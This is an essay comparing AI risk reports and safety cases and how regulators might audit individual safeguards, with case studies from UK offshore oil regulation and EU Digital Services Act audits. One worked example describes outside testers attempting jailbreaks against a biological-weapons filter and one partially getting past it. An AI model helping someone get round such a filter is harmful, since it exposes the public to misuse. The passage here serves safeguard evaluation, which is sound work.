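# Risk reports and safety cases in AI regulation, and how they could be split into audits of specific safeguards

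## Risk reports, safety cases and audits: what they are

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish long documents about the harm those models could do and the measures that limit it. Some of these documents are safety cases, which argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Others are risk reports, which gather the evidence about risk, favourable or not, and need not conclude that anything is safe. Either kind does little good until somebody outside the company can read it, check it and act on what they find. Regulators and auditors do that work in other industries, but governments have only begun to assign it to anyone for AI.

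Researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for risk reports in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. A reader commented that the law might make safety cases matter in a different way, if someone really evaluated them and could hold back a company's research when its safety was questionable. The reader was "less clear on how risk reports would tie in to regulation", but guessed that they "would get parted out to reports on how the company is doing" at various mitigation practices, "if those are transparent".

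To part out a car is to take it apart and sell the pieces. On this guess, a regulator would want separate reports on individual safeguards rather than rule on the whole document. The reports would cover safeguards such as the filter that blocks dangerous requests, the handling of incidents, and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model). The condition at the end matters because an auditor cannot check a practice that the company has not described to anyone.

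### The companies and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each law sets its own threshold for "near". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. It also includes companies that significantly extend an existing frontier model, for example by training it further or giving it tools. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) uses a narrower definition, which covers only organisations that design and train complete systems.

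A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when its models reach given levels of capability. It applies to all of the company's frontier systems. The company typically names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, explains how it will measure them and lists the protections it would add once a model crosses a threshold. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had such a framework in May 2025.

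A system card is narrower, describing the properties and risks of one system. Companies commonly use the name (or the older "model card") for the report on their latest release.

A safety case also concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues define it as a structured argument that uses evidence to show that the system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to deploy. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it before it goes to the decision-makers, though sometimes a regulator both reviews it and decides. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. The method developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that design rules alone got companies to think about their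 own hazards. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that critics think they give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write or review.

A risk report covers a company rather than a single system. Redwood Research defines it as a compilation of the evidence on the current and near-future level of catastrophic risk at that company. This includes whether the company kept its commitments, what went wrong (misbehaving models, security breaches, mistakes that would raise the risk if left unfixed), what employees think about the risks, and where there isn't enough evidence to rule out a danger. Writing the report takes at least a little interpretation, since someone has to decide which evidence matters, but the report need not state the overall level of risk.

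### One test result in two documents

To illustrate the difference, suppose a company puts a filter in front of its model to block requests for help with biological weapons. It then pays twenty outside testers to spend forty hours each trying jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to give help it should refuse. One tester gets a partial answer once, and nobody gets complete instructions.

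In a safety case, the company would use this result to support the claim that the filter stops people who want to misuse the model, and would have to explain why the result is good enough. It might argue that the testers were at least as skilled as the likely attackers, that 800 hours is more than an attacker would get before the company closed the account, and that nobody could build anything from the partial answer.

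A risk report would present the same 800 hours of testing along with their weaknesses. Each tester had forty hours, while a determined group could spend months. All of them wrote in English. The company changed the filter two weeks after the test and has not repeated it. One tester got past the filter, and nobody knows whether the trick would work again. The entry can present these facts without concluding whether the filter is adequate, and leave readers to judge that for themselves.

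A careful safety case would mention these weaknesses too, since Buhl and colleagues want its assumptions stated clearly. But its author must show that the weaknesses do not defeat the claim, or else give the claim up. The author of a risk report only has to find them and write them down. (Which of these duties makes for more honest documents is the dispute that Redwood Research's essay is about.)

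### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and an argument that joins them. Buhl and colleagues call the top claim the objective, and they add a fourth part, the scope, which fixes the conditions under which the whole thing holds. With the filter from the example, a very small safety case is a tree of five boxes:

- Top claim: when the company offers the model through its website with the filter on, the model does not add unacceptably to the risk of a biological attack.
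  - Supporting claim: the filter stops requests for help with such an attack.
    - Evidence: the 800-hour jailbreak test.
  - Supporting claim: outsiders cannot run the model without the filter.
    - Evidence: a security firm tried for a month to copy the weights and failed.

The argument is the reasoning that connects the boxes: outsiders can reach the model only through the filter, the filter stops the dangerous requests, and so outsiders get no dangerous help. The words about the website and the filter in the top claim define the scope, so if the company published the weights, it would need a new safety case, however good the old one was.

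The top claim could be false even if both supporting claims are true. Suppose several hundred employees can use an unfiltered version of the model for research, and one of them means harm. The filter works and the weights are safe, but the tree has no branch for employees. Someone who checked the two existing branches separately would find nothing wrong with either. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing the wrong conclusion by treating one part, or a simplified picture, as enough to judge the risk of the whole.

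Buhl and colleagues sketch a larger safety case based on a different argument, that the model is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. To support the claim that the model is incapable of this, the case sets out a series of red lines for dangerous capabilities, with evidence that the model crosses none of them. The scope specifies the model, who may use it (anyone with a free online account) and an AI assistant that flags suspicious activity to staff. It also includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. The developer has to write a new case once progress uses up this margin. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim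 that a case built this way would be sound.

### What an auditor can ask

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For a single safeguard, the auditor checks whether it is designed well, whether it is in place, and whether it worked over the period audited.

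An auditor can answer the design question mostly from documents. For the filter, the auditor compares the specification with the threat model, which describes a route by which the AI model could lead to serious harm, and judges whether a filter that worked exactly as specified would block that route. A filter that reads the user's messages but not the model's replies might fail this test.

To find out whether the filter is in place, the auditor has to check whether the live service runs the version the company described on every product through which customers reach the model. A short inspection can settle this.

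The last question is whether the safeguard worked as designed over a period, which is called operating effectiveness. To audit a twelve-month period, for example, the auditor needs logs covering the whole period, and checks randomly chosen days to see that the filter ran, that staff looked at what it flagged, and that somebody dealt with the outages. A filter that passed inspection in January may have been off for a weekend in June. This problem is worse for AI than for most products because AI systems change so often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

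None of these questions is easy to put to a promise as loose as "we will keep our safety case up to date". Homewood and colleagues describe how to turn such a promise into something an auditor can check. First somebody writes down the objective, the outcome that must hold: the safety case remains accurate after deployment. Then they list controls, which are the policies, processes or technical measures that serve the objective. The example has five:

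- two named people monitor the safety case;
- the engineer on call has a protocol for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- the company reviews its threat model every quarter;
- staff meet to check the safety case after each release.

The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and marks each one yes or no.

That mark records whether a control is in place, but checking whether the control works takes more evidence. According to Homewood and colleagues, process documents and internal reports let a reviewer confirm that controls exist, while staff interviews, working messages and walkthroughs, in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish, help verify that they function as intended. The sources in the second group are also more confidential, so an auditor who checks whether controls work needs access to more of the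 company's secrets. In this scheme, the company or a firm it hires also writes the controls before the reviewer arrives, so the company could choose controls that it knows it will pass. For this sort of reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria.

A compliance audit is an independent check of whether a company did what a law or its own framework requires. An adequacy assessment is an independent judgement of whether what the company does is enough to keep the risk acceptable. Suppose a company's framework commits it to reviewing its threat model every quarter. If it held four reviews last year, it complied. An adequacy assessor would judge whether four a year is enough when the AI model may have changed every few weeks. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction, but use compliance "review" where the standard is voluntary and keep "audit" for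 legal duties and more formal checks.

Questions about whether a safeguard is present and operating fall roughly under compliance, and questions about its design fall roughly under adequacy. The match is only rough because a safeguard can be well designed for its own purpose and still leave too much risk. An excellent filter, for example, does nothing to prevent theft of the weights. Whoever assesses adequacy therefore has to consider all the safeguards together, estimate the residual risk (what remains once they are in place) and compare it with some standard of acceptable risk. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case must explain why following the developer's framework keeps the risk acceptable, as well as show that the developer followed it.

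### Three ways to regulate

A regulator can accept or reject the document as a whole. Buhl and colleagues describe this approach for nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways, where a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. The company chooses its own methods and must show that they suffice, which helps when nobody can yet specify good practice. But the regulator needs enough expertise to judge a long technical argument, parts of which may be secret. It may approve a weak case, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it judged well. Under milder versions, a regulator could collect safety cases without any power to block a release, or a court could use one after an accident to decide whether the developer was negligent. Accepting or rejecting the whole document works less well for a risk report, whose author need not claim that the system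 is safe. The regulator would have to draw a conclusion about safety as well as judge it.

The reader guessed that the regulator could split the document into audits. Somebody would list the practices that the report's reassurance depends on, turn each into controls, and send in an auditor to ask one or more of the three questions about each. The regulator would then act on the failures. Each auditor would need a narrower skill and could see less of the company's secrets, since an auditor checking how the weights are guarded doesn't need to read the biological weapons tests. But an auditor who looks only at the filter, or only at theft by outsiders, will not notice the employees with unfiltered access. Brundage and colleagues accept audits of particular domains, provided that together they cover a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance.

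The regulator can also regulate safety practices directly instead of requiring a document. A law could name the safety tests a company must run or the protections it must keep around its weights, and inspectors could check for those. Such rules are public and usually short, so companies know what they must do, and inspectors can apply the same rule to every company. However, the regulator has to know in advance which practices work, and a rule that was sensible when it was written may later lock in a poor method. Developers also have little reason to do more than the rules require. Buhl and colleagues think good rules are probably hard to specify for frontier AI, because the systems are new, they change quickly and nobody fully understands how they work. But they find no clear-cut answer in the abstract to whether rules or safety cases are better.

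An inspector who checks a filter under a direct rule may do exactly what an auditor does with one part of a split report. But when the regulator splits a company's own report, the list of practices to check comes from the company rather than from the rule. The company can therefore adopt a better safeguard, describe it in the next report and have an auditor check it. Under direct rules, it may have to keep the old safeguard running until somebody amends the rule.

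## Offshore oil and gas: a safety case checked part by part

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and his recommendations changed how Britain regulates the industry. *Major Hazard (Asset Integrity) Key Performance Indicators* (Lauder, 2012), a paper from the trade body Oil & Gas UK, reports that the law moved from prescribing what operators had to do towards setting goals for them to meet. Responsibility for offshore safety passed from the Department of Energy to a new division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work. Regulations requiring a safety case for each installation followed in 1992.

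Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, describes a prescriptive rule about water for fighting fires that looked sensible but was counter-productive, partly because concentrating the available water where it mattered would have been far more effective. An operator that writes a safety case can instead plan for its own platform. Under the British system, independent specialists check the equipment piece by piece to make the case easier to judge.

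### What the operator has to show

The current rules are the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015. An operator may not run a production platform until it has sent the regulator a safety case at least six months in advance and the regulator has accepted it. For mobile drilling rigs, the notice period is three months. The regulator for oil and gas is HSE acting jointly with a government minister.

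The safety case must contain enough detail to demonstrate that:

- the operator's management system is adequate to keep it within the law and to manage its contractors;
- the operator has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- it has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks, including their likelihood and consequences, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control them.

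A major accident includes any fire, explosion, loss of well control or release of a dangerous substance that kills or seriously injures someone on the installation, or has significant potential to do so. Serious structural damage and major environmental incidents can also count.

Inspecting one part of an installation can't confirm that *all* the hazards have been identified, so the regulator has to read the whole safety case and judge whether anything is missing. The measures that control the risks are easier to check separately, because many are pieces of equipment that someone can test.

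### One valve, from hazard to test

Suppose that gas leaks from a pipe on a platform and catches fire. The operator should already have put several barriers between a leak like this and a disaster. Lauder sorts them by what they do:

| Type of barrier | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Prevention | Sound pipes and vessels, control of sparks and other ignition sources, a sound structure |
| Detection | Fire and gas detectors |
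| Control | Emergency shutdown system, blowdown system (which releases pressure), isolation valves on the seabed |
| Mitigation | Firewater systems, fireproofing, a temporary refuge where the crew can shelter |

An emergency shutdown valve is a control barrier. It closes off a pipe so that a fire can burn only the gas already past the valve.

The operator first has to put the valve on a list of safety-critical elements (the 2015 Regulations call them "safety and environmental-critical elements"). A part of the installation belongs on the list if its failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or if one of its purposes is to prevent or limit such an accident. The shutdown valve meets both tests, and so does the software that triggers it, since the definition covers computer programs.

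An independent verifier then comments on the list, and the operator must write down any reservations the verifier has. This helps catch omissions like the employees with unfiltered access in the AI example. The operator can still leave an item off the list, but its records will show that the verifier objected.

The next part is a performance standard, which states what the valve has to do. Powell (2008), then head of HSE's Offshore Division, gives the maximum time a valve may take to close as an example of a measurable criterion. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the operator's fire analysis shows the crew can shelter safely as long as the valve shuts within 30 seconds. The standard is then 30 seconds. A technician can test the valve with a stopwatch, without following or even seeing the fire analysis. The safety case can therefore be split into separate checks, with the regulator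 assessing whether 30 seconds is fast enough and the verifier checking only whether the valve closes in that time.

The verification scheme sets out how the verifier will check the valve and how often. It has to ensure that each element is suitable initially and stays in good repair, so it covers both the design of a safeguard and something close to its operating effectiveness. The verifier draws up the scheme or advises on it, and examines the design documents and the equipment, with tests where appropriate. Lauder explains that in practice verifiers review the operator's inspection and test records and watch some of the tests.

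For the imaginary valve, a verifier might read the design certificate, go through a year of test records and then watch the valve take 45 seconds to close. The verifier would report this to the operator and recommend a repair. The operator would have to take appropriate action and record it.

Verifiers grade their findings from 1 to 3, and a level 3 finding prompts a letter of reservation or concern to the operator. Level 2 findings are common. Lauder reports that in a voluntary industry scheme covering more than 200 installations, verifiers made eight to eleven per installation every quarter from early 2009 to early 2011. He adds that the maintenance specialists who reviewed these numbers were typically comfortable with them, particularly as some findings may concern administration rather than hardware.

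The verifier must never have been responsible for the thing it examines, and must be independent enough of the operator's management to stay objective. But the operator appoints the verifier and receives its reports. The regulator has less direct access to these reports. The operator must keep them at an address it has given the regulator. When it submits a safety case, it must also consider the verifier's reports and reservations, then state that the list of elements and the plans for maintaining them are suitable. The public learns even less, although HSE's annual statistics have included the industry's figures on verification findings since 2011.

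### What inspectors found on the platforms

By 2004, HSE had reason to doubt how well this was working. Powell recalls that much of the equipment had reached or passed the end of its intended life, and that operators had cut staff and maintenance when oil prices were low in the 1990s. Two people had died in 2002 as a direct result of integrity failures, meaning that equipment had failed to do its job safely. So between 2004 and 2007 HSE ran an inspection programme, Key Programme 3, covering nearly 100 installations belonging to 33 operators and owners.

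HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes the inspection method. Each team had three inspectors, two of them technical specialists, generally from different disciplines. They used standard templates in the company's offices and on the platform. They marked each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, green for compliance, or white if they had not tested it. They also scored tests of individual elements, such as emergency shutdown valves and the dampers that close ventilation ducts. A committee later reviewed the reports and gave each platform one overall colour per topic.

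The results were poor, even though every installation had to have an accepted safety case. The trade publication Offshore Technology reported that 58% of the installations visited were red or amber for the physical state of their plant, and that 16% of these were red, meaning they were breaking the law. Inspectors also found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, according to Safety and Health Practitioner's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). Powell considered the main structures and the main pipes and vessels reasonably well controlled. Among the safety-critical elements, he worried most about the maintenance of the temporary refuges' ventilation and doors, and of the deluge systems that spray water on a fire. All of these had been key issues after Piper Alpha.

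The verifiers had not revealed these problems. Lauder calls the programme a "wake-up call" for the industry and the regulator because it exposed shortcomings that had gone undetected despite what he considers robust regulation.

Powell's findings help explain how this could happen. Many performance standards were too generic to measure, and some companies used the same standard on all their installations even though the equipment differed. Operators often had no acceptance criteria, the results that would confirm an element met its standard. Onshore managers therefore could not tell whether safety-critical elements met their standards, and a verifier would have had trouble too. Operators also did too little full-loop testing, which tests everything from the detector to the valve together. A valve that closes when a technician presses a button beside it can still stay open in a fire if the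 detector never sends the signal.

Splitting the safety case created a different problem with equipment that was not on the list. Powell found that companies poorly understood how the decay of ordinary equipment could affect their control of a major accident. In Occupational Health & Safety's *Three-Year Probe of UK Offshore Industry Finds Problems* (2007), his colleague Ian Whewell similarly told companies to take a "holistic approach" and check all the parts that have to work together.

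Small faults can add up even when every item is on the list. One manager may reasonably postpone a repair to a gas detector while another reasonably postpones one to a fire pump. If both serve the same part of the platform, two of the barriers against a leak there are weak at the same time. HSE served a notice on BP over its Bruce facility in November 2014 after finding that the operator had not considered the cumulative effect of a huge maintenance backlog on safety (Offshore Engineer, 2016). Auditing one element at a time will not reveal such cumulative effects unless somebody has the job of putting the results together.

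The industry replied, in the Offshore Technology article, that the installations were not unsafe, since HSE would otherwise have had a duty to shut them down. This is a fair point about immediate danger, but Key Programme 3 measured the condition of the barriers. A broken deluge system does no harm until there is a fire, and a safety case is meant to ensure that the system would work in one.

The programme did lead to changes. In July 2008, during a parliamentary debate marking twenty years since Piper Alpha, the government commissioned a review of the industry's progress, according to HSE's *Key programme final reports*. Safety and Health Practitioner reported that the review found good progress and more work to do. The industry also began to track three indicators across companies: releases of oil and gas, verification findings, and overdue maintenance on safety-critical equipment.

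### Safe on paper

The harshest criticism of safety cases in Britain arose from an aircraft accident. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looks back on the official review he led.

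The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturers had finished about eighteen months earlier. It took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's review, as quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. The crews who flew the Nimrods and the engineers who repaired them had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, with 40% of the risks still open or not properly dealt with. Those included the risk that killed the crew, which was that fuel and very hot pipes lay close together in a bay with no fire-extinguishing system. The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years.

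He found similar faults in other military safety cases. They were too long and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Outside consultants who didn't know the equipment wrote many of them, and auditors tended to check the process rather than the quality of the argument.

Lord Cullen heard much the same about the railways in his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Splitting a safety case into equipment tests mainly helps with the first complaint. A verifier who watches a valve close is checking what happens on the ground, but a good result does not show that the operator has enough valves or has put them in the right places.

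Checking the Nimrod case item by item might well have helped, because many entries were visibly unfinished. An inspector sent to the bay with the hot pipes would have found no fire suppression there. The inspector would also have needed the authority to make somebody act on the finding.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to remind people that the documents are about managing risk rather than assuming safety. He recommended that the regulator and the armed services write them in-house, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. His worry resembles the one behind Redwood Research's preference for risk reports. But he agreed with researchers at the University of York that a risk case should still argue that "the risks are controlled".

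Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes a more basic objection. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached, as the first of her criticisms. An engineer who has to show that a valve will close in time collects the tests it passed and finds reasons to discount the ones it failed. If the same engineer is asked for all the ways the valve could stick open, she looks for corrosion. Hobbs suggests in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias.

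In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Leveson also describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

The bias probably damages some parts of an offshore safety case less than others. If the operator set the 30-second limit before the test and an outsider times it, a result of 45 seconds is hard to explain away. The fire analysis that produced the limit and the decision about which hazards to include leave far more room for bias. The verifier does not test those parts, so they depend on a regulator willing to challenge the operator.

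Defenders of safety cases dispute how serious the bias is. One contributor to a system safety mailing list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no difference between how assessors work under a safety-case regime and in civil aviation. Some companies present the same case for the same equipment to assessors in both. This is one person's experience, and it concerns assessors more than the people who write safety cases.

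In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk but reject other criticisms, including the claim that companies only write the case after finishing the system. The offshore rules support them on this, since an operator must notify the regulator of a new platform's design early enough to take its comments into account, and must set up the verification scheme before completing the design. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly.

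### Whether the regime reduces accidents

Zotov claims that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea and stopped after the safety case regime began. Given the deaths in 2002, he must mean disasters on roughly the scale of Piper Alpha. Even so, very large accidents are rare, and a couple of decades without one could be partly due to better equipment or luck.

Leaks are more frequent, so they make a better measure. According to Lauder, reported releases of oil and gas fell from 226 to 126 a year over the sixteen years to the end of 2011. Major and significant releases, which are the most likely to kill people, fell from 148 to 51.

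It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from safety cases. Lauder's records start in 1996, four years after the first regulations, so they can't be used to compare releases before and after. Total releases were still at 265 in the ninth year, and most of the fall came later, during and after Key Programme 3. By the end, the industry had also set itself a target of halving releases in three years. Serious releases fell much earlier, from 148 to 83 over the first nine years, which fits the view that the regime was already helping. But these are raw counts, not adjusted for how many platforms were operating or how much they produced.

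Habli and colleagues reviewed the wider research and judged the evidence for the value of safety cases to be poor. Reports of successful projects are mostly detailed anecdotes, and researchers lack controlled studies and public examples. They propose asking instead whether a safety case regime beats the alternatives, and in which circumstances, since any safety method costs money that a company could have spent on another. The North Sea figures don't allow that comparison, but they do suggest that an accepted document was not enough, and that conditions improved when inspectors examined the equipment and the industry began publishing the results.

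### What made the split possible

The 2015 Regulations can define a major accident largely by listing physical events, because the industry already knows them. British companies had been producing gas offshore for 25 years when the first safety case rules arrived. Fires, blowouts and structural failures threaten platforms everywhere, so most platforms have the same kinds of barrier. This let HSE use one set of templates at nearly 100 installations, and a verifier who knows shutdown valves can be useful on almost any platform. However, if nobody has thought of a hazard, the list will include no barrier against it for a verifier to check.

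Each barrier also needs a standard that two inspectors would apply in the same way, such as a closing time for a valve rather than an instruction that the valve be "fit for purpose". Operators wrote many vague standards even though ordinary instruments can measure most of what matters in this industry.

The regulator's powers give the operator a reason to act on a verifier's findings. The regulator can refuse a safety case before the platform starts work, and it can order the operator to revise an accepted one. If it rejects the revision, it can suspend the whole case, and the platform must stop operating until the regulator lifts the suspension. It can also prohibit operation if it considers the proposed measures against a major accident insufficient. The operator may appeal to a minister, but the decision stays in force during the appeal.

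The operator must also follow the procedures in its own safety case. Breaking the Regulations is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, so promises in a safety case are much harder to abandon than those in a voluntary policy.

The operator has to review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years. To make a material change sooner, it generally has to send the revision to the regulator at least three months ahead and wait for acceptance. That delay is tolerable for a platform that will stand for decades, but it would be long for an AI model that changes every few weeks.

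## Online platforms in the EU: risk reports audited duty by duty

Large online platforms also change every few weeks, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) still makes their owners pay for an outside audit once a year. The law covers services such as Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and the marketplace AliExpress. It is probably the closest existing model for splitting up a technology company's risk report, because the auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each of the company's legal duties.

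The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services, enforces the rules, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Peers (2026) records in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026.

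Four articles of the Act set up the system:

- Article 34 requires the company to assess its service's systemic risks every year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights.
- Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds.
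- Article 37 requires it to pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year.
- Article 42 requires it to publish the risk assessment, the audit report and its reply to the auditor. It may redact confidential information or security weaknesses from the public versions, but it must give regulators the complete ones and explain what it removed.

### A conclusion for every duty

The auditor goes through the Act paragraph by paragraph. In YouTube's audit report for 2024, Google (2024) gave its own view of whether the service complied with each of more than sixty duties. The Commission set the rules for auditors in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which allows three conclusions on a duty:

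- "positive" means that the auditor has reasonable assurance that the company complied;
- "positive with comments" means that the company complied, but the auditor either has remarks about the benchmarks the company supplied or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion;
- "negative" means that the company did not comply.

So the audited company supplies the benchmarks. An auditor who finds them too weak can say so in a comment, but the company still passes.

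The separate conclusions then determine an overall opinion. Amazon (2025) explains in its audit report that the overall opinion is positive only if every conclusion is positive. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

The companies and their auditors must use standard templates, which makes it easier to compare platforms on a single duty. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, for example, uses the audit reports to compare how social media platforms let influencers label paid posts.

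### One duty at X

Article 34(2) requires a company to examine how features of its service influence the risks. These features include the recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees), content moderation, advertising and the use of data. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes FTI Consulting's 2024 audit of the social network X on this duty.

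FTI took its criteria from the four features named in the law, and it found basic gaps in X's analysis of all of them. X claimed to have a separate document assessing the risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce it. FTI also objected that X had counted its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under that policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and FTI expected X to also consider that leaving the posts up might add to the risk.

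FTI reached negative conclusions on this duty and on the duty to mitigate risks. X refused to implement FTI's recommendations. It replied that the Commission was already investigating it, that nobody was yet sure what the duties required, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. The next year X hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

FTI could fail X without deciding how much risk is acceptable, because the law lists what an assessment must cover and X had left some of it out. FTI would have had more trouble with an assessment that covered every feature but contained bad reasoning about each one.

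### Precise duties and open-ended ones

Auditors completed 19 of these audits in 2024 and 23 in 2025, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). Temu, a Chinese marketplace, and the pornography site XNXX should also have published reports in 2025 but had not done so by December. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results. KPMG is therefore partly describing its own work. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of auditors' conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% the year before. Results varied widely between duties:

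| Duty (2025 audits) | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have a contact point for authorities (Article 11(1)) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell people who report illegal content what was decided and how to challenge it, without undue delay (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
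| Examine how the service's features influence those risks (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The audit results probably differ because the notification duty is easier to test, not because platforms are better at managing threats to elections than at sending notifications on time. An auditor can test the notification duty by sampling user reports and checking when and how the platform replied to each, but has no similar test for whether a platform has done enough about threats to elections. Auditors both pass and fail companies outright when they have a clear test, but otherwise they rarely fail a company and often attach comments when they pass it.

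The narrowest part of Article 34 requires companies to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. In 2025, 87% of services received a positive conclusion on that duty, which fits this explanation.

Albert read all nineteen reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked only procedure on the open-ended duties. They looked at whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risk and had linked each risk to a mitigation. They usually recommended clearer policies and better records.

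Platforms must, for example, assess risks before launching a new feature that is likely to have a "critical impact". To find a breach, an auditor would have to decide that a feature met that description and that the platform had launched it without an assessment. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search instead recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out an assessment, which leaves each company to decide which features need one.

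KPMG also distinguishes between testing a company's controls and substantive testing, in which the auditor checks directly whether the company met the duty. At the fashion retailer Zalando, controls were often in place, but the auditor never found them sufficient to support an opinion, so it always did at least some substantive testing. An AI auditor might likewise have to examine a filter's responses to real requests if the developer's records of its own checks are not detailed enough.

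The way auditors divide the duties can also change the percentages. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, but it had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Its auditor had given one conclusion for each article of the Digital Services Act, and KPMG counted that conclusion against every duty within the article, so a single failure could count several times. There is also reason for some caution about the year-on-year improvement, because four services were new in 2025 and X had replaced its most critical auditor.

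### What the Commission found

In July 2026 the Commission announced that the marketplace AliExpress had failed to assess and mitigate the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). KPMG had audited AliExpress in 2024 but gave no opinion on either duty because the Commission was already investigating.

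According to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*, the Commission ran its own tests and found that AliExpress often recommended or advertised illegal products before removing them, and that many stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them. Sellers could get around the compliance checks by listing a product in the wrong category. AliExpress had judged its moderation by a single number, which did not properly measure whether illegal products appeared or came back in similar forms.

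AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes a company statement that the Commission had ignored AliExpress's "sound risk management framework". The company may well have had a framework on paper, which is what auditors had mostly been checking for, but the Commission fined it because illegal products were still reaching customers.

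The case against Temu also depended on evidence from outside the company. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. An independent testing organisation bought products from the site for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had small parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. The Commission doesn't mention an audit in its list of the main evidence.

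The Commission reached this conclusion by comparing the company's estimate of the risk with an independent measurement and finding a large gap. It did not first have to decide how many dangerous chargers are acceptable. An auditor could do the same for some claims in an AI developer's risk report. If the developer reports that its filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, the auditor can test the filter with dangerous requests of its own. The method works less well for catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no cases to sample.

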